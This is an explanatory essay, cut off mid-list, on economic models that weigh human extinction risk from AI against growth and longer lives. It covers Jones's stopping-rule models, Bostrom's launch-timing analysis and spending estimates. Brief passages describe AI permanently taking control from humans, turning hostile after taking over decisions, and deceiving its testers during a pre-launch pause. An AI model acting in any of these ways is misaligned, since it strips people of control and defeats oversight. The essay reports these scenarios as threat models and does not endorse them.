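# Human extinction in economic models: why the tradeoff is hard to accept and whether it is legitimate to calculate it

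## What does it mean to put human extinction into a cost-benefit calculation?

Economists sometimes include human extinction in a model as one possible outcome of a policy or technology. They give it a probability and weigh it against gains such as higher incomes or longer lives. The best-known recent case is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, which concerns advanced artificial intelligence. Jones supposes that using AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the US average of about 2% over the past 150 years, but also carries some chance of killing everyone. He then asks how much of that risk the extra growth would justify. Under one set of assumptions, it would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction.

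Government economists use most of the tools in an economic model of human extinction to judge pollution limits and road safety measures. One extra term in a standard formula represents extinction.

### From small risks to a value per life

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst adds up a policy's gains and losses in a common unit, usually money, and checks whether the total is positive. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains how this works for pollution rules. The benefits are what people would pay for lower risks and other improvements, and the costs are the resources used to cut pollution. Some people usually lose even when the total is positive. A positive total is taken to mean that the winners could, in principle, compensate the losers and still be better off. Nobody has to pay that compensation, and the test doesn't account for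 who gains and who loses, so the EPA treats it as one input among several.

Many policies reduce deaths, so analysts need to put a money value on a lower risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Dividing one person's payment by the size of the risk gives the same answer: $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, works through the same example with $900 and gets $9 million, about the average that American labour-market data implied at the time.

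Researchers mostly infer these payments from wages. An average American worker in Viscusi's data faced a yearly risk of death on the job of about 1 in 25,000. At $9 million per statistical life, that risk implies about $360 a year in extra pay. Other researchers look at what people spend on safer products, or ask them what they would pay to reduce a risk. The value per statistical life rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million in the version that took effect in March 2026.

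The $10 million in the example is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk. It does not mean that anyone has agreed to die for that sum, and the EPA says explicitly that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Whether the same rate applies to a risk that everyone shares is a separate question.

### Gambles with income and life

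The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $10. When the stakes are large, money is a poor measure because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists therefore convert consumption (the goods and services a person uses) into utility, a score for how well off the person is, and take the expected value of that score, called expected utility. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

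Suppose a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's average income and 6.5 at double that income, and being dead has a utility of 0. A new technology has a 90% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the dead count as having no income, expected income rises by 80%, to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times today's level, but expected utility falls from 6 to 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85.

The bet breaks even at an extinction risk of about 7.7%, because a 92.3% chance of 6.5 is worth the same as a certain 6. This is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is no worse than stopping. If extra money kept more of its value, so that doubled income scored 6.7, the cutoff would be a little over 10%.

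Jones's models are more elaborate, but they have this basic structure. He also sets the utility of death to zero. Any other number would do, since the choice only sets the scale, but the results then depend heavily on how far above zero the utility of an ordinary life is. Jones derives that distance from the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from wage data.

### Adding up the future

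How much extinction counts in a cost-benefit calculation depends partly on when its costs fall, because most economic models give later years less weight. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At 3% a year, a benefit of $100 ten years from now counts as about $74 today, and at 7% it counts as about $51. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the office overseeing US federal regulation has instructed agencies to use both rates. The usual reasons for discounting are that money could earn a return elsewhere and that people prefer good things sooner.

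A discount rate that looks modest has extreme effects over centuries. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh pointed out that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. His claim holds by a wide margin, since 1.05 to the power of 500 is about 39 billion.

A social welfare function combines these pieces in a formula that adds up everyone's utility over time. Leigh's version includes a survival term, S:

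W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the utility people get from their consumption at time t, and e^(−ρt) discounts it at the rate ρ. The integral adds this up over all future time, and E takes the expected value because the future is uncertain. S_t equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 from extinction onwards. Jones also multiplies by the number of people.

The scores from the earlier gamble illustrate how the survival term, S_t, works. Over a hundred years with no discounting, life at today's income adds up to 600 points. A depression that halves consumption for ten years might lower the score from 6 to 5 in each of those years, which reduces the total by 10. Extinction at the end of year ten reduces it by 540, because S_t drops to zero and the remaining ninety years add nothing. Over a thousand years, the depression still reduces the total by 10, but extinction reduces it by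 5,940. An ordinary disaster can also kill a great many people, and a model can count those deaths, but some people survive, consumption recovers, and later years still add to the total.

Since S_t is always either 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability that humanity still exists at time t. A constant risk of extinction therefore has the same effect in the formula as a discount rate, as *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows in detail. Individual deaths don't end the sum if births replace the people who die, because the population stays the same size. After extinction, nobody is left to have children, so the sum ends.

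An awkward consequence is that a higher risk of extinction makes the future worth less. If the yearly risk is 0.1% and nothing else reduces the weight of the future, the whole future is worth 1,000 years of present utility. At a yearly risk of 1%, it is worth only 100. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. This exception is large, since the point of prevention is to reduce the risk, but it does not remove the effect entirely. Permanently halving the yearly risk adds 1,000 years' worth of utility if the risk starts at 0.1%, but only 100 if it starts at 1%.

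### Which catastrophe, and how likely?

The survival term falls to zero only if everyone dies, but much of the literature, including the titles of Jones's papers, uses the wider term "existential risk". Shulman and Thornley, following the philosopher Toby Ord, define an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one such catastrophe, and Growiec and Prettner mention another, in which an AI system permanently takes control from humans without killing them all.

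How a catastrophe is defined can change its probability by a factor of fifty. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates that, over the next hundred years, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000. The estimates differ because humanity might recover from even a terrible war, if only after millennia. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment. Modellers who use that 5% in a survival term are therefore counting disempowerment as death.

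Economists speak of risk when the evidence supports a particular probability, and of deep uncertainty (or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight) when it does not. A house fire is a risk because insurers have long records from which to calculate its probability, which Leigh puts at about 1 in 300 a year. There are no such records for extinction. Shulman and Thornley think its probability can be estimated anyway, and rely on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. Growiec and Prettner call beliefs about the extinction rate highly speculative. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model as "completely made up", chosen to illustrate how the tradeoff works. The calculation runs the same way with an invented probability as with a measured one, so a reader cannot tell from the result which was used.

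### What people do with the result

How much an invented number matters depends on how the model is used. Jones said in 2023 that he aimed to clarify which assumptions drive the answer. He uses simple models to "elucidate the economic forces" at work, and does not claim to settle exactly whether to stop AI. He changes the curvature of utility, or the effect of AI on lifespans, and reports how far the cutoff moves. Invented probabilities do little harm for this purpose, as long as everyone remembers that they are invented.

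Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to invest in reducing the danger. He multiplies a value of $10 million per statistical life by a 1% risk of death, so removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. The sensible budget also depends on how much risk the spending removes. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They add that the estimates need not be very accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risks exceed some low value. A government that overestimates the danger wastes money, but it can recover from that.

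The same mathematics can also be used to justify a gamble, if someone estimates the risk and finds it below the cutoff. Jones's 2023 model contains this inequality, though he does not use it to recommend going ahead in the real world. Justifying the gamble takes more than knowing that the risk exceeds some low value. The risk has to be reliably below a ceiling, and whatever the modeller left out has to be unimportant. Jones himself notes that his model omits the possibility that investment in safety might lower the risk, in which case it might be better to wait. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, which he acknowledges many people would reject. A number that illustrates why curvature matters could therefore be a terrible reason to act, especially since nobody would be left to correct the estimate if it was too low and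 everyone died.

### What "illegitimate" can mean

People who call these calculations illegitimate may have quite different complaints in mind, and answering one of them does not dispose of the rest. A person could accept a budget for asteroid defence that economists worked out in this way, and still deny that a company may stake everyone's life on the same formula. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, yet questions several steps in his method. The complaints fall under six headings:

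- Price: the loss of humanity may have no money value, or at least none that economists can derive from what people accept for small risks at work. Chevalier notes that the usual settings for the value of a statistical life do not involve extinction.
- Aggregation: Jones has to assume that losing everyone costs the sum of what it costs to lose each person, and Chevalier doubts that this matches what societies would really pay.
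- Decision rule: even with the right values and the right probabilities, expected utility might be the wrong way to choose when one of the outcomes is final.
- Probability: the evidence may be too thin to support any figure at all. Chevalier also asks how the public could judge whether policymakers are spending enough when the chance of disaster is subjective and uncertain.
- Consent: most of the people whose lives are at stake never agreed to the bet, and some of them would see little of the gain.
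- Public use: a result that is harmless among specialists may mislead once politicians or companies repeat the number without the assumptions behind it.

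## How can a model find a one-in-three risk of extinction worth taking?

The one-in-three result comes from a model in which a social planner makes only one decision, how long to run an advanced AI system. The planner is an imaginary person who wants the highest total utility for everyone. Each extra year of AI makes people richer but also adds to the chance that it kills them all.

### The stopping rule

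Jones writes g for the yearly growth rate while the AI runs, δ (delta) for the yearly probability of extinction, and T for the number of years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and reaches c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT). He simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T, faces the whole risk immediately and, if it survives, consumes the higher amount for ever. Expected utility is then:

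EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Here N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. Each scales the result by a factor that doesn't depend on T, so neither affects the choice of T. In this model, a planner who cares a great deal about later centuries stops at the same point as one who barely cares about them.

To find that point, Jones needs to compare a gain in consumption with a loss of life, so he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

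v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The term u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. If v is 6, a year of life is worth as much as six years' consumption. The ratio can exceed 1 because it measures the value of a year of life against the last dollar a person spends, which does much less good than the first.

Another year of AI raises consumption by g and brings a probability δ of losing v. The extra year is worthwhile while δ × v(c) is below g, so the planner stops when v(c) = g/δ. With the utility functions Jones concentrates on, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. Growth therefore moves v closer to the level at which the planner stops.

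Jones uses a value of $10 million per statistical life, or $250,000 per year of life for a 40-year-old who might have 40 years left. Average US consumption is about $40,000 a year, so today's v is roughly 6.

### Forty years of AI

In the main case, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is therefore 10, so the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

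How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. Jones starts with log utility (γ = 1), under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) equals 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years. The probability of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of extinction.

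For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A factor of 55 is close to the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries today.

The gamble is worth taking because utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, and a 67% chance of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7. That is only 12% better than stopping at once, which gives 6. If the 55-fold increase were offered as a single take-it-or-leave-it bet, the planner would accept any risk below 40%, because a 60% chance of 10 also gives 6. The 33% is below that cutoff because it is the risk the planner runs after choosing the best moment to stop.

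In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones calls it surprising that people with log preferences would take the bet.

### How the result collapses

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.67%, which is 10% divided by 6. Jones remarks that the range of uncertainty about δ surely includes both 1% and 2%. If so, the model cannot be used to decide whether to run AI for 40 years or not at all.

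Under log utility, once the yearly risk is below that threshold, making the AI safer raises the total chance of extinction because the planner runs it for so much longer. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, the stopping rule allows about seven years of AI, with a total extinction risk of 9.5%. At 0.5%, it allows 140 years, with a total risk of 50%. The total approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. After those 140 years, people would consume about 1.2 million times as much as today, but log utility still counts the next doubling as highly as the first.

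The planner accepts much less risk when extra consumption loses value faster. With γ = 2 and v = 6 today, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at double that and 6.9 at ten times that. Utility is bounded because no amount of consumption can raise it to 7. The value of a year of life, v, reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. The planner stops the AI after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops it after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

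Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a curvature (γ) above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour fall in that range. They also point to a weakness that their model shares with Jones's. The same γ has to describe both how willing people are to shift consumption between years and how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and nobody knows how closely the two are related. The evidence counts against log utility as a description of most people's spending, but it is much weaker support for any particular attitude to extinction.

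### Infinite income

Jones then builds a second model with births, deaths and growth over time. The planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and the extinction risk occurs only once, at adoption. The result is therefore a true risk cutoff. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which is a version of what technologists call a singularity. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

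| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth little if utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, it raises utility from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, for that gain. But ordinary 2% growth would also raise utility towards the ceiling, though more slowly. At Jones's discount and death rates, that halves the value of getting there immediately, and the cutoff drops to 7.1%. With γ = 3, the ceiling is only 6.5 and ordinary growth approaches it faster, so the cutoff is 2.6%.

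If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling. Infinite consumption then brings infinite utility, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of it beats any finite future, so the planner accepts any risk of extinction below 100%. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1. The result comes more from the utility function than from anything about AI. Even if the function fits people's choices between ordinary incomes, no data support it at a million times those incomes, and the result depends entirely on utility at that level.

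### Longer lives

When utility is bounded, halving the death rate affects the cutoff far more than infinite income does. With γ = 3, it raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". An extra year of life adds a full year's utility however rich people already are, while each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

The size of the effect follows from the discounting. The planner's discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1% a year. Adding a death rate of 1% gives 2%, at which a constant yearly benefit is worth 50 years' utility. Halving the death rate to 0.5% lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises that value to nearly 67 years. This makes the future a third more valuable, so the planner would accept up to a 25% risk of losing it even if extra income did nothing for people's wellbeing. The extra income from AI accounts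 for the few percentage points above 25% in the table.

Caring more about the future makes the planner more careful, but only if AI does not lengthen lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (it can be negative because it includes births), the highest extinction risk the planner accepts for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. This cutoff reaches zero if nothing reduces the weight of the future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90%, even at γ = 3.

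Population growth explains this. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Without AI the combined rate is 0.55%, which gives the future a weight of about 180 years. With AI the rate is 0.05% and the weight is 2,000 years. A planner who adds up everyone's utility will accept a very high risk of extinction for a future with eleven times the weight. Jones argues that permanent population growth is not essential to the result, and offers a second example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population once, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. That is still enormous, but it means much of the 90% figure came from endless growth.

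Jones published *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The question in its abstract is the same as in the working paper, but the economics had changed. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary for readers without economics, describes a revised model with two discount rates, one for future generations and one for a person's own later years. Lowering the first rate gives future generations more weight whether or not they have AI, so it no longer multiplies the benefit of longer lives. The cutoff for halved mortality stays near 25% even when future generations count fully. The most extreme figure in the working paper therefore depended on using one rate for both purposes.

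The accepted risk in these models depends on how additional people are counted, which remains an open choice. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The accepted risk of extinction was 52% when every additional person counted equally, and 8% when additional people counted for much less as the population grew.

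### Growth without AI, pauses and delayed disasters

In Jones's first model, the economy grows only while the AI runs, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI stops. In the case that changes most, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer uses AI at all. The effect is small when AI growth is very fast or γ is 2 or more.

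Houlden also lets the planner pause for six months to work on safety, in a case with 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises expected utility only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it adds 3.27% to the value of the future. A planner with high curvature gains little from a lower yearly risk because it intends to run the AI only briefly, so this result is not a strong argument against pausing. Houlden's results for longer pauses need more caution, because a correction in August 2025 reported that the code had settled on local optima and that a corrected version found worthwhile pauses the original had missed.

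Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come later. In their model, AI takes over economic and political decisions, and growth accelerates to between 5% and 40% a year. An AI system hostile to human interests might kill everyone immediately, as in Jones's second model. But a system that starts out well might turn dangerous later, or the side effects of rapid growth might build up until they become lethal.

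If growth reaches 30% and the discount rate is 3%, a planner with log utility accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%, or even certain extinction if it comes at least 42 years after the takeover. With γ = 1.5, the tolerable immediate risk falls to 0.28%, and certain extinction has to be at least 196 years away. (The paper's text puts the risk at 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) These two limits are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, the years after year 196 make up about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, which is the most the planner will give up for faster growth.

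For the gradual case, Growiec and Prettner let the yearly risk rise with consumption towards a maximum. At the same growth and discount rates, the planner tolerates a maximum of 1.7% a year under log utility and less than 0.01% a year with γ = 1.5. Curvature therefore remains central after allowing for delay. But with delay, a planner using a discount rate that governments use for roads and dams can also accept the certain death of everyone's grandchildren, a result that most people would find hard to defend.

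### Bostrom's surgery patient

Longer lives matter more than money in Jones's model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. On this person-affecting view, the people who would never be born after an extinction lose nothing.

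Bostrom compares humanity developing AI to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. The patient might die in surgery, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up, and waiting for a better surgeon means living with that risk for longer. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically.

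His first model needs one line of arithmetic. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added just 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33%. That matches Jones's famous number by coincidence, and no increase in income is involved.

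### What happens when waiting is possible

The first model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but meanwhile people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years and a launch at a risk of 32%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which takes about 1.7 points off the 68% chance of reaching the long life. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the small difference. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at launch. Starting from 99%, the wait is 22 years and the launch still comes at 32%.

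Being able to wait thus lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 32% without any change in whose lives count. The best launch date depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk halves every year, the best plan is to wait four years and launch when it is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so the planner launches immediately at a 50% risk.

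Bostrom adds three refinements, one on top of another. He discounts future years of life at 3%, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally gives extra years diminishing value. Applied to the 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, his formulas give these results:

| Version of the model | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 9 years | 32% |
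| With 3% discounting | 15 years | 23% |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | 6 years | 37% |
| Also with diminishing value of extra years | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours waiting here because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the next few decades keep most of their value. Better lives after the launch favour launching sooner. The last refinement has a modest effect, partly because Bostrom uses a mild curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value their own health and lifespan. (This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's γ for consumption.) In the first model it would lower the 97% cutoff only to about 93%. Bostrom observes that few people would risk their life on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but would accept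 a 40% chance of immediate death for the same prize. Probably few people would, and the studies did not ask about lifespans of 1,400 years.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time between its completion and its launch. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years between completion and launch. If the planner can also influence the earlier period, speeding it up is often best. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the launch date should depend on the results. He warns that real pauses could go wrong, for example by driving development into secret military programmes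 or by becoming a permanent ban.

The motto depends on the assumption that a burst of safety progress follows the system's completion. Bostrom gives reasons to expect one, but he assumes the sizes and lengths of the phases. If a completed system could deceive its testers, or if someone else could steal or launch it during the pause, the period he treats as the most productive would also be among the most dangerous.

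### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

Critics have objected most strongly to counting only existing people. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and this model doesn't count that as a loss. One defence is that most people give priority to those now alive, since voters and governments spend far more on present needs than on the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't mean people give the future no weight. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries, and many people say they care whether humanity continues.

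Even a little concern for later generations considerably lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their best possible life expectancy for the sake of those who come after. With the same 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the timing formula gives a wait of about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%. A planner who gave future generations equal weight would wait much longer.

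Another objection is to using life-years to represent what people want. People now alive may wish for happy children, for the world not to end, or for a world they can still understand, and a count of years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he suggests that these preferences roughly cancel out. But his argument addresses affection between living people, not their wish for humanity to continue, which is the preference extinction would most plainly frustrate.

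The model also has no outcome worse than death. Several critics point out that AI could leave many people in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to whoever controls it. Others doubt that everyone would receive the longer life. Both possibilities make a launch less attractive, because permanent servitude would be a greater loss than 40 years of life, and leaving some people out would shrink the average gain.

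Some critics object to treating superintelligence as the only alternative to ordinary death, since medicine might extend lives without it. If ordinary progress doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the launch-or-never cutoff would fall only from 97% to 94%. In the timing model, though, the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 18%, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom includes such medical breakthroughs as a variation and agrees that they would justify longer delays. But he does not estimate how likely they are, so we can't tell how far the main results should shift.

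Bostrom has replied that the first model shows that, under the stated assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and that it was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He regards the exclusive focus on existing people as one element that a fuller moral theory might include, and does not defend it as the correct view. The paper states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The reply is fair about the 97% figure, since the later models were built to correct it. But the objection about future generations applies to every model in the paper, including the ones behind the motto.

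### Which assumption drives each number

Changing one assumption removes each of the most extreme results. The first four rows below come from Jones's models and the last from Bostrom's.

| Result | Main assumption | After changing it |
|---|---|---|
| 33% risk for 55 times the consumption | Each doubling of consumption adds equal utility (γ = 1) | 4% with γ = 2 |
| Any risk short of certainty for infinite consumption | Utility has no ceiling | 7.1% with γ = 2 |
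| 25–30% risk when utility is bounded | AI doubles lifespans | 2–7% if lifespans stay the same |
| Over 90% risk for doubled lifespans with little discounting | Lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever | 50% if births stay constant |
| 97% risk for 1,400 more years of life | The only choices are now and never | 32% if waiting cuts the risk by 5% a year |

The accepted risk depends on the value of a year of life as much as on any of these, though that value gets less attention. In the main case of Jones's first model, with log utility, the planner accepts a 33% risk because a year of life is worth six years' consumption (v = 6). If it were worth eight, the planner would run the AI for 20 years and accept an 18% risk. If it were worth ten, the planner would never start the AI.

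The same assumption explains why Growiec and Prettner get a cutoff of only 0.28%. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption instead of using the value of a statistical life, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption, about 70 times Jones's figure. If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and curvature but set v to Jones's 6, the cutoff rises to about 16%.

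## How much does the same method say we should pay to prevent extinction?

The same value of a statistical life that lets Jones's planner accept a large risk of extinction also supports spending very large amounts on safety. In Jones's 2025 paper on spending, the planner chooses only how much income to give up to make AI less dangerous, and no longer whether to run it.

### The comparison with Covid

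Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of Americans by Jones's figures, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in one year as people cut back economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison is loose. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the lost income prevented. Jones also says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country too, so each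 has a reason to let the others pay.

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. By that measure, removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person. That sum buys protection for the rest of a person's life, so Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. To go further, he needs a model of how much risk the money removes.

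### Jones's spending model

In the model, a typical person lives through a period of T years and then faces a single risk of extinction. The person has income y, spends x of it on safety, and chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

Here δ(x) is the probability of extinction after the spending, V is the utility of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts that utility. The best budget is the one at which another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption.

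In the main case, the danger comes after ten years, and its probability is 1% before any spending. Half of this risk cannot be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, spending another year's GDP removes half of what is left of that part, and so on. A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left by the time the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Curvature (γ) is 2, and the model gives no weight to future generations.

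His answer is that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the main case | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
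| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. In about two-thirds of the simulations, the budget was at least 1% of GDP, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

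Jones chose the ranges and made every value within them equally likely, because no data exist to favour some values over others. The two-thirds figure is therefore not the probability that such spending is justified. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7%.

### An error in the units

The 15.8% result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $7.5 million per life, so nobody weighing costs against benefits would choose to pay that much.

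The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones uses ten years of spending to calculate how much risk it removes, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The model therefore counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counts the cost of all ten, the first dollar spent on safety in the main case buys only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation and has a best budget of about 5% of GDP a year.

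Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 that the best budget for computer security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same limit to controls on AI agents. The limit also holds for the formula that Jones uses for extinction risk. In his main case, the expected loss from the removable part of the risk is 0.6 years' GDP. The best budget could therefore never exceed about 0.22 years' GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending was.

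The corrected model still recommends large budgets if the starting risk is higher. With a starting risk of 5%, it recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year. The starting risk would have to be 10% instead of 1% to justify Jones's 15.8%. The paper's broad claim that society should spend a lot may still be right, but a 1% risk does not support it under the paper's assumptions about how effective the spending is.

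### A programme that the US government could fund

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of programmes would pass the tests that US agencies already apply to safety rules. They count catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so their argument does not depend on whether anyone survives. It has four steps:

1. Americans alive today have on average about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combine to at least 17% over a century, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At least five in every nine people would die.
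2. The programmes would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent accidental nuclear war, and AI safety research.
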